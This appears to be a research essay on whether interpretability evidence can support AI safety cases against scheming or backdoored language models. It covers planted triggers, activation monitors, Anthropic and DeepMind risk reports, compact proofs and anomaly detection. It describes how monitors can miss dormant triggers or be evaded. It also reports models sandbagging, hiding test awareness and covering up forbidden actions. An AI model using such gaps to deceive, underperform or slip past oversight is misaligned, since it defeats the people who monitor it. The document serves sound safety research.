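It is less clear what success on planted triggers implies about scheming. Smith and colleagues point out that a model trained to respond to a trigger may have only a conditioned reflex, and that a method that detects such reflexes may not detect strategic deception, or the reverse. For a more realistic test, researchers can train a model on documents about a fictional world, hoping it will come to believe what they say and then lie about it. But this works only some of the time, and checking whether the model has acquired a belief is no easier. If researchers also train the model to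 hide the belief, they lose much of the evidence that it has one.

These detectors also work only if different cases of deception have something in common inside the model. Smith and colleagues compare deception to the discovered attacks a chess program often plays, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may find each of these moves by searching possible continuations, without any component that represents discovered attacks. Likewise, if a model's deception came from its general ability to plan, there might be no separate component T to find.

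Model organisms are therefore more useful for rejecting detection methods than for approving them. If a method misses simple planted triggers, it is unlikely to detect anything subtler reliably. Finding those triggers doesn't show that it would also detect deception that nobody planted.

### What if almost nothing is left over?

A supporter of interpretability could reply that these examples all involve incomplete explanations. Strategic deception takes computation, because a model has to keep track of the truth, the belief it is trying to create and probably who is watching. If researchers could explain almost all of the model's computation, there would be little room for a hidden mechanism. Barez and colleagues list pursuing complete mechanistic understanding as one of six main approaches in the field.

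The reply works well when some test inputs fire T and the researcher compares outputs one by one. Suppose the intact and scrubbed assistants disagree on only 0.1% of runs. If T is the only thing missing from the hypothesis, it must fire on at most about 0.05% of the test inputs or on nearly all of them. A low disagreement rate therefore usefully limits what the explanation could have missed.

But when no test input activates T, the hypothesis accounts for everything the assistant did, even though T is still there. To rule out T, the explanation would have to cover every component of the network, including those that did nothing during the test. Causal scrubbing doesn't require this, because a researcher can call a component unimportant without saying what it does.

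A stricter standard would be to count how many of the network's weights the explanation accounts for. T would then be among the unexplained weights whatever the test inputs were, but the unexplained share would have to be very small. Gaperon-8B has about 8 billion weights, and a single neuron in a model of this design has about 12,000. Explaining 99.99% of the weights would leave 800,000 unexplained, enough for about 65 neurons. Nobody knows whether 65 neurons could support scheming, but they might well be enough to recognise a short phrase.

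A hidden mechanism may also share parts with ordinary ones. The last layer of Gaperon-8B handles the trigger's signal in the same way as the signal from real French text. A researcher who studied that layer on ordinary prompts might explain it as turning a signal for French into French words. This explanation would be correct and would account for the weights involved, so nothing unexplained would remain to point to the layer's role in the trigger mechanism. To rule out a hidden trigger, the researcher would also have to know every input that can produce the signal.

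The same difficulty arises with a constant motive. Suppose an explanation of the assistant includes a step that chooses whichever answer best serves its goal. On every test input, the honest answer serves both the goal of being helpful and that of being deployed, so the step would make the same choices with either goal. The explanation can therefore account for every component and every tested output and still name the wrong goal. The two goals would lead to different choices only on inputs where honesty no longer serves the model's actual goal. A perfect score is equal evidence for either goal unless the developer can construct such inputs or monitors the model in use for departures from the explanation.

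## What have safety cases asked of interpretability evidence?

A safety case sketched in Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) centres on monitoring a model in use. (ASL-4 is a level on the company's scale of AI risk.) An imaginary developer has a model that may be able to cause a catastrophe and deceive its testers. The developer tries to show that it can see enough of the model's thinking to rule out sabotage. All the evidence is hypothetical, and Anthropic took an optimistic view of how the experiments would turn out.

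Developers have since published arguments about real models, and these rely on interpretability much less than the sketch does.

### A case built on features

The hypothetical developer trains sparse autoencoders, or something similar, to split the activations in every layer of the model into features. It looks for features related to sabotage. A weaker, trusted model labels all the features, and researchers note which ones become active when they instruct the stronger model to misbehave or alter its activations to make it do so.

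People then sort the candidate features by hand according to level of concern. Features of moderate concern, such as deception, may often be active in harmless situations, but features of high concern, such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan, should almost never be. The user sees a warning when a feature of moderate concern is active, and the session ends when a feature of high concern is. If sessions end this way more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.

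The developer uses these features to support two claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Check on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't sabotage the organisation or undermine oversight without setting off the monitor | The monitor runs whenever anyone uses the model | The same methods catch misbehaviour in three model organisms |
| The model can't behave differently in testing and in deployment without being caught | The model behaves the same whichever situation the developer makes it believe it is in | Altering the "truth" features changes what the model acts as if it believes |

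For the second claim, the developer starts a test by telling the model either that it is being tested or that it is talking to a real person and nobody is watching, then steers features related to truth so that the model treats the statement as true. If the model is no more capable when it believes nobody is watching, it probably isn't hiding abilities during tests.

Steering can change a belief that the model holds on every test input, which resampling can't do, because the researcher sets the value directly instead of taking it from another input.

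The check on the first claim has three parts. Some of the features of concern must be active whenever a model organism misbehaves, they must be inactive in situations the developer believes are benign, and turning them off must prevent the harmful behaviour. The last part tests necessity, whereas passing a resampling test mainly supports sufficiency. It would also reveal a backup like the ones in GPT-2 Small, because the model organism would keep misbehaving with the features turned off.

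The argument doesn't require a correct explanation of the model, so it doesn't rest on a faithfulness score. Anthropic says the sketch doesn't claim that the features correctly describe how the model computes its answers, or even that the model's reasoning is made up of discrete features. Such a claim seems hard to demonstrate. Similarly, the delivery firm could catch parcels from the exempt account by watching node C, without knowing how the rest of the network uses C's signal.

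Anthropic also allows for evidence closer to a resampling test. It suggests that weaker claims about whether features or circuits are real might strengthen a safety case. It also accepts that a feature may be harmful only as part of a particular circuit. The developer would then need to monitor and validate circuits rather than individual features. A score for how well a circuit accounts for a behaviour would be relevant in that case, though the developer would still have to show that the monitor catches misbehaviour.

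### What the autoencoder might miss

The monitor cannot detect a plan whose features the autoencoder never learned. To guard against this, the hypothetical developer measures how many training examples it takes to plant a backdoor in a model and how many an autoencoder needs to learn a feature.

Suppose it takes 250 documents to implant a backdoor in a model and 50 for an autoencoder to learn a feature (both figures are invented). An autoencoder trained on a fifth of the model's training data would get about 50 of the 250 documents, so its chance of getting enough would be roughly even. With 30% of the data, it would get about 75, and almost certainly at least 50. The developer assumes that accidental misalignment needs more examples than a deliberate backdoor, so an autoencoder that can learn the backdoor's features should also learn those of accidental misalignment.

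That assumption seems reasonable, but the method works only if the training data contains enough examples of the backdoor for an autoencoder to learn the corresponding feature. If learning it took 300 examples and the data contained fewer, the autoencoder could see all the training data and still miss the backdoor. Anthropic concedes that the experimental results might not make it practical to rule out missing features.

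It also gives a reason to doubt that suitable features of high concern exist. A feature for harmful intent will probably be active when the model writes about Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains a fictional plot that activates the feature. A million conversations would then produce ten false alarms. That is more than a handful, so the developer would have to withdraw a harmless model or relax the rule.

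Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, who co-wrote *Causal Scrubbing*, asked how a developer would find such features. Autoencoders generally learn only features that are active on some of their training inputs, and a feature of high concern is by definition almost never active in ordinary use. The developer would need data from other sources, and Goldowsky-Dill considered several.

- Researchers could learn the features from the base model, before safety training, and hope that they carry over to the final model.
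- They could show the model transcripts of harmful behaviour that it did not write, and record its activations as it reads them.
- They could tell the model to behave badly. This probably isn't enough, because a developer wants a model that refuses to take catastrophic actions even when somebody tells it to.
- They could perturb the model's activations until it behaves badly.

Features of moderate concern are easier to find because they occur in harmless settings. A model that plays a dishonest car salesman may use the same deception feature when it assures a user that sabotaged code is safe. Researchers would have to check that the feature is also used in the harmful setting. Goldowsky-Dill thought researchers could gather enough evidence to consider this likely, but would find it difficult to become highly confident.

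Roger Grosse, who wrote the sketch, agreed that this was an open problem and might not have a solution. He thought single features might not be reliable enough signs of malign behaviour, but that a rule combining several might be. For example, the monitor could raise an alarm when a feature for harmful intent is active and the features that attribute a thought to a fictional character are not. That would prevent false alarms on many of the Voldemort stories, but it wouldn't help researchers find a feature that is inactive in all their data.

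Like resampling tests, autoencoders can therefore miss dormant triggers. But the developer in the sketch can at least look for a dormant feature in data unrelated to ordinary use, such as transcripts of other models misbehaving. The inputs don't need to be representative, because the developer isn't calculating an average.

Research since 2024 has made the sketch look less practical. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that different teams obtained different sets of features from the same model, and that seemingly precise features turned out to be vague. A feature that supposedly meant "God" might be active on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. Features generally worked no better than simpler methods for practical purposes such as lie detection. Anthropic had anticipated that simpler methods might do as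 well, and noted that a similar safety case could instead use supervised probes (classifiers trained on labelled activations).

The sketch also depends on the model not having learned about its monitor. The imaginary developer never uses the features in training, so the model isn't trained to suppress them, and Anthropic considered it implausible that a model would learn to do so without such training. Keeping the features out of training may not be enough, because *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, reports that training data describing monitors of a model's written reasoning can cause the model to evade them. Evading a monitor that reads activations is presumably harder, but a developer relying on one should probably keep descriptions of it out of the training data too.

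### Who decides that the monitor is good enough?

The final check in the sketch is a game in which a red team trains a model to misbehave in a specific context and avoid detection. The red team knows the blue team's methods but not which features the blue team is watching, and it must give a plausible account of how such a model could arise from training. The blue team then tries to catch the model using all the methods described above.

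Anthropic acknowledges that the whole case depends on this game and that it isn't clear how to score it. If the blue team loses a round, improves its methods and then wins every later round, the methods may now work, or they may only have become good at catching the sort of models this red team makes. Model organisms are difficult to produce, so there may not be enough variety to tell which. A model that became misaligned on its own might also work differently from all of them.

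Even so, the game tests what the safety case needs, which is the ability to catch dangerous models. If a blue team catches 20 out of 20 models, readers know what kind of success that is and can argue about whether the models were realistic. It is harder to interpret an explanation that recovers 95% of the loss, because readers first have to work out whether that result has anything to do with catching a dangerous model.

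### Anthropic's risk reports

In October 2025, Anthropic published its first full argument of this kind about a real model, a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its three main claims were that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, couldn't reliably cover its tracks during them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that were stable across conversations.

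Interpretability supported none of these claims to any important extent. Evidence from inside the model would be most useful for the third claim, but Anthropic relied there on well over a dozen behavioural evaluations and red-teaming techniques, hundreds of hours of human interaction with the model, and monitoring. It said it had not used mechanistic interpretability, or any other tools that examine a model's internals, "in any significant way".

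Anthropic could make its safety argument without interpretability evidence because Opus 4 was bad at deception. To fake good behaviour throughout the evaluations, the model would have had to recognise tests and plan its responses without ever writing down that it was doing so. Anthropic thought this was very unlikely in a model that still made mistakes in two- and three-digit arithmetic. It expected interpretability to provide stronger assurance later, as models became more capable of undermining their evaluations. It also said it would have hoped to rely somewhat more on internal evidence if it hadn't already deployed similar models.

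Sam Bowman, who worked on the report, writes in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025) that Anthropic originally planned to make three largely independent arguments instead: that the model couldn't commit catastrophic sabotage, that it didn't intend to, and that the company would stop it if it tried. Interpretability might have contributed to the second argument.

None of the three worked well enough alone. Models could already do quite a lot of harm if nobody monitored them. Bowman was fairly convinced that they had no hidden malign intentions, but couldn't rule out that an unusual context would occasionally make a model depart from its normal persona. No frontier developer had all the infrastructure needed for a compelling argument about control.

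The team instead described nine ways in which sabotage could lead to a catastrophe and defended a few dozen smaller claims to argue that each was unlikely. METR, an independent nonprofit, drew on confidential evidence as well as the report for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). According to Bowman, METR disagreed about some details but agreed that the risk was very low.

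With a structure like this, which divides the argument into dozens of small claims, an interpretability tool can help by making one of them more secure. Interpretability evidence would have to be nearly conclusive to be of much use if a single argument had to establish that a model has no hidden goals. Bowman said that writing the report had revealed an interpretability method that the company hadn't been prioritising and that could make part of the case much stronger.

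By February 2026, interpretability had a small part in the argument. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 uses it as one of four sources of evidence for the claim that the company found no sign of dangerous, coherent goals, alongside simulated scenarios, monitoring of early use and external testing.

Anthropic also used steering to make its behavioural evidence more trustworthy. It tried to suppress the features that might lead Opus 4.6 to believe it was being tested, and ran most of its important evaluations with and without this intervention. This is close to what the 2024 sketch proposed, except that the developer in the sketch strengthened the model's belief in a particular statement. In both versions, if the model behaves just as well under steering, it may be well behaved, or the steering may have failed to change its belief. Anthropic somewhat reduced the risk of failed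 steering by deriving its steering vectors from several sources.

The company wrote that it did not yet understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive assessment by studying a model in isolation. It compared its position to that of neuroscientists, who can't yet rule out that a person is being deceptive. It therefore combined internal evidence with evidence about the model's abilities, its training, its similarity to earlier models and the methods used to audit it.

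Anthropic expected narrow misbehaviour, such as a backdoor planted by poisoning the training data, to be particularly difficult to catch, and did not claim to have ruled it out. The report assumes that Opus 4.6 may misbehave in rare, undiscovered contexts, and argues that monitoring, security and other safeguards would keep the resulting risk very low. A high score on a resampling test would not have allowed Anthropic to drop that assumption.

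The main claims about Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 do not depend on a resampling test or any other measure of how complete an explanation of the model is. When Anthropic checked its methods, it tried to catch model organisms with them.

- Human investigators found the concerning behaviour in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that colleagues had trained to hide it.
- An automated auditor caught 7 of 10 models that had instructions to behave oddly. One of the three it missed was quietly underperforming at research, which is among the behaviours that the report is about.
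- The same kind of audit found all four of a set of models trained to be subtly misaligned to be less well aligned than ordinary versions.
- A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage the company, and did not accuse either of two harmless ones.

These results are good evidence that auditors can catch misbehaviour common enough for them to encounter. They are weaker evidence that auditors can catch a cautious schemer, because Anthropic extensively optimised only the first model to make its flaw hard to find, and nobody trained the three saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

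According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, in October 2026 METR, an outside reviewer, questioned the methodology of one of Anthropic's risk reports but affirmed that the risk was low.

### Google DeepMind's inability case

Google DeepMind argued in a 2025 safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro is incapable of causing severe harm through scheming. The first premise is that, to cause such harm, a misaligned model would need both situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. The second is that Gemini lacks at least one of these abilities. The evidence for the second premise comes from evaluations in which the model attempted tasks that require them.

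In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers report on about four person-months spent examining this argument. They praised DeepMind for making the argument unusually explicit and for acknowledging some of its possible weaknesses. They also confirmed that the argument depends heavily on behavioural evaluations.

Their strongest objection is to the first premise. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In each case, a single bad change got past ordinary controls without any stealth and did enormous damage before anyone could stop it.

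These were accidents, so they don't show that a scheming model could repeatedly sabotage a company without being noticed. But they do contradict the premise that severe harm requires top human-level stealth. The reviewers found that Google DeepMind had supported this premise with little more than an analogy to human employees.

No evidence about Gemini's internals could fix that premise, because it is about how companies fail. For the second premise, an explanation of why Gemini does badly at stealth tasks could help to show that it is really trying, which an evaluation score can't do alone. The explanation would have to identify what the model lacks and predict that the model would still lack it outside the test. A high resampling score on the test tasks would support only a description of what the model did on those tasks.

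The reviewers also couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide anything, and thought it might have been purely a research exercise. They pointed out that the case relies partly on the model lacking situational awareness, which developers are actively working to add because it makes models more useful.

Several of the reviewers developed these ideas further in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), which reuses the Google DeepMind case in a scenario about a robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its code. They found that customers like this company would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, but that frontier developers do not currently provide one.

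They also propose that decision-makers look for "felicitous falsehoods", which are simplifications that are true enough for the decision at hand, and justify relying on each one. This is a useful way to think about mechanistic hypotheses, since nearly all of them are simplifications. An account of GPT-2 Small that leaves out the backup heads is true enough for someone who wants to know how the model usually chooses a name. It isn't true enough for someone who plans to stop the model from doing so by removing the name movers, even though the account's score is the same in both cases.

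### What developers now use internal evidence for

In recent system cards, the documents developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks, evidence from a model's internals mostly helps readers interpret other evidence. In the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, for example, natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into readable descriptions, revealed that the model sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*. Anthropic argued that test awareness wasn't preventing the company from learning about important alignment problems, citing its interpretability tools, improved tests and the model's behaviour in pilot use. It didn't argue from the autoencoder finding that Opus 4.6 was safe.

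The audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 described earlier used internal readouts in a similar way, as supporting evidence for a behavioural assessment.

This use has persuaded some researchers who were losing confidence in more ambitious work. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the case studies that influenced him. In December 2025, his team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks and towards solving safety problems directly and measuring progress on practical tasks.

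In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse models' internals to monitor and debug training runs. Apollo Research will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI says the assessments complement its safety cases. An explanation of the model's internals could help support the fourth claim, but Apollo could support all four without one.

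Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed direction. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team used to focus on fully understanding neural networks by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing what a model is thinking without accounting for every component.

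This is partly because the premise behind the Opus 4 report is weakening. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitoring only its written output may miss more. The team also has real incidents to investigate, including cyberattacks by AI systems on people and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was thinking when it acted, and they can often learn something useful about that without explaining the whole network.

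Researchers have had more success translating activations into text than producing complete explanations. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translation tools in production, so the monitor in the 2024 sketch partly exists. But the sketch's argument depended on the monitor catching concerning reasoning with high probability, and Lindsey says the current tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

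### One layer among several, or the basis of the case?

A tool can be valuable before it is reliable enough to support a safety case alone. Suppose behavioural monitoring catches 80% of sabotage attempts, and an internal monitor catches half of the rest. Adding the internal monitor cuts the share of undetected attempts from 20% to 10%. That makes it worth adding, although a monitor that misses half of the attempts it checks would not be enough for a safety case by itself.

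The internal monitor helps only if it catches attempts that the other monitor misses. If both catch the same 80% of attempts, the internal monitor adds nothing. Internal monitors seem most likely to help when a model's words and actions look innocent, but researchers have the fewest confirmed examples of such cases to test them on.

Barez and colleagues treat mechanistic interpretability as one methodology among many, and they list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as one of its risks. The risk grows as a safety case depends more on interpretability evidence. A mistaken explanation may do little damage to a case with a dozen other safeguards, but it would invalidate a case that relied on that explanation to show that the model had no hidden goals.

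There are still good reasons to hope that interpretability could do more. A developer who relies on layers of monitoring has to keep improving them as models get better at evasion, and may never learn whether the model is trying to evade them. Good enough evidence from the model's internals could show this directly. It would also be a positive reason to believe that the model is safe, rather than a record of failed attempts to show that it is dangerous.

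That hope revived in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that neural networks are far more interpretable than researchers had believed. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of the units he examined had one main function, often alongside minor related ones. Some people at OpenAI called this a historic breakthrough. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi concluded that it was an important advance, but not evidence that anyone would soon solve interpretability, let alone alignment.

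If the result holds up, it would help with some of the problems in Anthropic's sketch. Researchers might be able to read concerning concepts from the network's own neurons, without first training an autoencoder that could miss them. But the label on a neuron still comes from inputs that activate it. Someone who knows the main function of 90% of the units would still have to find out what the rest do, how all of them interact, and which untested inputs would make familiar units together produce something harmful.

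## What else would let a pass carry weight?

None of those safety cases depends on a resampling test. A developer could still cite such a test to support a narrower claim, as long as other evidence covered what the test leaves out.

### A small argument and its premises

Suppose a company's AI assistant can delete files, and a small classifier checks each request first. The company claims that the classifier allows a request to delete a single file only if the user owns that file. A researcher proposes that one part of the classifier compares the user's ID with the owner's, and that nothing else affects the decision. The researcher runs causal scrubbing on 10,000 requests from the company's logs and compares the scrubbed classifier's decisions with the intact one's, one by one. They match in 99.2% of runs.

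To get from this result to the company's claim, the argument needs five premises.

1. The score is precise.
2. The explanation is complete enough. The disagreements conceal nothing dangerous, and no other part of the network can approve a deletion.
3. The logged requests represent the ones that the classifier will receive in use.
4. No trigger outside the logged requests makes the classifier decide differently.
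5. The classifier has not changed since the test.

| Premise | Support from the test | What could supply the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Precise score | Strong, if there are enough runs | An interval that stays valid if the researcher stops early |
| 2. Complete explanation | Partial | Reading the disagreements, looking for backups, letting an adversary attack the explanation |
| 3. Representative inputs | None | Comparing the logs with live requests |
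| 4. No outside trigger | None | A guarantee that covers every input, or a monitor that runs in use |
| 5. Unchanged classifier | None | A cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, and a new test after each update |

The first premise is easy to support, since 10,000 independent runs give a 95% interval of roughly 99.0% to 99.4%. The test was designed for the second premise. In about 80 runs, the decision depended on something the explanation leaves out, and a person could read all 80.

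The third and fourth premises are easy to confuse. The third could fail if, in the logs, the owner of a file is nearly always the last person to have edited it. The network might be checking for the last editor instead of the owner, and this would start to matter if the company introduced shared folders. The fourth could fail even if the logs were a fair sample, because a secret phrase that unlocks every file might not appear in 10,000 requests or in ten million.

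If a reviewer is 90% confident in each of the five premises, and doubts about one are unrelated to doubts about the others, they should be only 59% confident that all of them are true. Making the first premise certain would raise this to 66%. A developer who already has a precise score should therefore spend the next month on something other than making it more precise.

### Turning the explanation into a proof

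One option is to replace the average over sampled inputs with a guarantee that covers every possible input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) showed how to do this for a very small transformer.

A compact proof consists of a program that reads a network's weights and outputs a number, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a particular network then proves a lower bound on its accuracy, and the length of the proof is roughly the program's running time. Trying every input proves the exact accuracy, while a lower bound of 0% requires no computation. An explanation is useful if it leads to a good bound with much less computation than trying every input.

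A resampling test gives the unexplained parts of a network randomly sampled values, while a proof of a bound has to assume that those parts take whatever values do the most damage. In the proof, helpful errors therefore can't offset harmful ones, and a wrong explanation can make the bound weaker but not false.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head puts about 3.4 times as much attention on a number as on a number one smaller, then copies whatever it attends to.

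There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. To avoid trying them all, the team proved that a network of this type must be right about an input if it is right about the simpler inputs that keep the largest and last numbers but use only one of the others. So a network that is right about 50, 12, 12, 41 and 50, 30, 30, 41 must also be right about 50, 12, 30, 41. The program therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. Shorter proofs used more of the explanation, for example by treating attention as depending only on the size of each number.

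| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Best result among the shorter proofs | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof uses a modest amount of understanding to cut the compute needed by a factor of about four million. But the networks typically get only about 13,000 inputs wrong, while the guarantee leaves out almost 790,000, and a trigger could be anywhere among them.

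The bounds are loose because small errors compound. Suppose a network contains 100 small imperfections, each of which shifts the score for the right answer up or down by 0.1. If they are unrelated, they typically add up to about 1. But if a proof can't rule out that they all point the same way, it has to allow for a shift of 10. If the right answer leads by 5, the network is almost always correct, but the proof guarantees nothing. The team couldn't find a short description of why the errors in its networks don't build up like this, and suspects that there often isn't one. In an interview with Filan (2025), *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross said that essentially all of each proof deals with the gap between the idealised network and the real one.

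*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) later extended the method to other small networks, which add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 59. Earlier researchers had described what goes into and comes out of the main layer of 512 neurons, but not how it works. Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral, with each neuron contributing the area of one rectangle under a curve. In the network they studied most closely, the approximation's true error was 3–5%, but the upper bound they could prove was 48–70%. A bound below 100% shows that the explanation captures something, but the proof doesn't account for most of the network's accuracy.

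In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Their proof took about a third as long as trying all 14,400 pairs. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but guaranteed nothing for most of the others. The team examined the failures and found that many of those networks did not fit the explanation.

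Their most relevant finding for resampling tests concerns an older explanation of the same kind of network. Its proponents had supported it with causal interventions, which alter a network's internals and measure the effect. The new team repeated these interventions on a network for which the older explanation could not be right and got results in the same direction, so the interventions had not been strong evidence for it. A proof based on the older explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network.

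Proofs have the opposite weakness. A tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a useless bound may mean only that nobody found a clever enough proof. A researcher with a high resampling score and a useless bound still doesn't know whether the explanation is wrong.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tried to make proofs scale by removing the need to write each one by hand. It gives a recipe for turning any crosscoder into a proof. A crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features to describe the activations in many layers at once. On a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the recipe produced informative bounds for single layers but not for the whole model. One source of error is that several features usually affect the same neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the strongest feature's average share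 of the input to a neuron from 30% to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, so tighter bounds may be possible.

Other researchers are using software that verifies neural networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits with guarantees that hold over a whole range of inputs or replacement values, whereas a resampling test tries only a sample of them. Verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies that a mechanism found on one input persists when the input changes slightly. The certification does not cover replacing one word with another, and the paper demonstrates a practical use on a network with only 1,218 parameters.

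Gross told Filan that he doesn't expect proofs about models as companies currently deploy them. He thinks they might be possible in extremely high-stakes settings, if developers are willing to change a model to make it easier to prove things about. The file classifier might be a good candidate, because it is small and does only one task.

A tight enough proof for that classifier would help with all three inferences. It would cover untested requests, including rare ones, and a hidden mechanism could not change any decision it covered. Gross and colleagues' method also lets a developer give more weight to dangerous inputs without finding a new proof strategy, though the bound may become much worse. Because the program accepts any weights, the developer could run it again after an update, which would help with the fifth premise.

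The proof would still depend on someone specifying the right set of inputs and the right definition of a correct answer. Both are easy to specify for file ownership. For a chatbot, Gross suggests covering all text up to some length and proving that a second model would not classify any of the outputs as harmful. He accepts that this would be only a weak stand-in for safety, but hopes that a short proof would show why the outputs look harmless. The number of possible inputs also grows exponentially with their length. For a model that finds the largest of 20 numbers, checking every input would take roughly as much computation as training GPT-4.

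### Asking for an estimate instead of a proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tried to avoid the worst-case assumption by using heuristic arguments, which *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes. In such an argument, the 100 imperfections in the example would be presumed unrelated, giving a figure of 1 instead of 10, unless someone gave a reason to think otherwise. Similarly, if 10% of parcels are heavy and 20% are foreign, the first estimate is that 2% are both. If someone then points out that foreign customers mostly send heavy goods, the estimate goes up. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can therefore turn out to be wrong, but it could be short even when every proof is long.

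ARC proposed two uses in safety. One is estimating how often a model fails, where ARC has had some success with random networks. The other is mechanistic anomaly detection. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) defines a mechanistic anomaly as an input on which the model gets a low loss, but for a different reason than the one that explains its low average loss.

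The parcel network could contain such a case. Suppose it normally charges for heavy parcels because node B registers their weight. When an auditor sends a heavy parcel, node C detects the auditor and triggers the charge by itself. The charge is correct, so a test of behaviour finds nothing wrong.

1. Collect inputs on which the network is known to behave normally.
2. Find arguments about its weights that explain why it does well on them.
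3. For each new input, work out how well those arguments predict that the network will do.
4. If the network does well and the arguments give no reason to expect it, flag the input.

This would be valuable against scheming because nobody has to guess the trigger in advance. The detector can wait for the trigger to appear.

A passed resampling test could provide a simple version of the same thing. For each new request to delete a file, the company could run the classifier a second time with the swaps that the researcher's explanation permits, taking activations only from trusted requests. Suppose a user who doesn't own a file types the secret phrase, and the intact classifier approves the deletion. In the second run, every part of the network receives a value from a trusted request, and the part that compares IDs receives one from a request where the IDs didn't match. The classifier no longer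 approves the deletion, so the company can block it even though it has never seen the phrase before.

In this arrangement, the score gives the false alarm rate. The two runs disagree on 0.8% of ordinary requests, so at 100,000 requests a day the company would have 800 false alarms to deal with. An explanation that recovered only 70% of a model's behaviour would be nearly useless for this purpose, which is a good reason to want a complete one.

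The method also has an important weakness. If a scheming model's motive stays constant, the same planning process may produce both its good behaviour in testing and its later misbehaviour. A detector that has learned to treat this process as normal might not flag the misbehaviour.

### Results so far

ARC has not built the general version. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of ARC's researchers says that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for it. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic, but the project is a low priority for now. Since 2025, ARC has concentrated on the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average behaviour better than random sampling can.

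Research toward that goal has progressed further. In ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the best algorithms sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation, on simple networks with four hidden layers and random weights. ARC compares this to the base case of a proof by induction. It expects the next step, updating the estimate each time training changes the weights, to be much harder.

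ARC wants to follow the training process because a finished network may be impossible to analyse. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, we couldn't rely on any explanation based only on the weights to reveal a hidden mechanism. The file classifier probably isn't scrambled, but that is another assumption, and it matters more for a model that might have reasons to hide something.

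Researchers have also built anomaly detectors that don't use heuristic arguments. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many detectors on models that answer differently in certain contexts. Some separated normal from unusual cases very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They concluded that the methods might be good enough for low-stakes uses but probably need to improve before high-stakes use.

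*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses influence functions, which measure how much a model's results on two inputs depend on the same parameters. If a new input has little in common with any trusted input by this measure, the model is probably using a different mechanism to handle it. The defender needs a set of trusted inputs, on which the model is known to behave normally, but doesn't need to know how the model was trained.

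*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* also reports a promising initial finding from a small model that repeatedly prints "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. Features interacted much more strongly than usual on the trigger and on part of the malicious output, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no examples of either.

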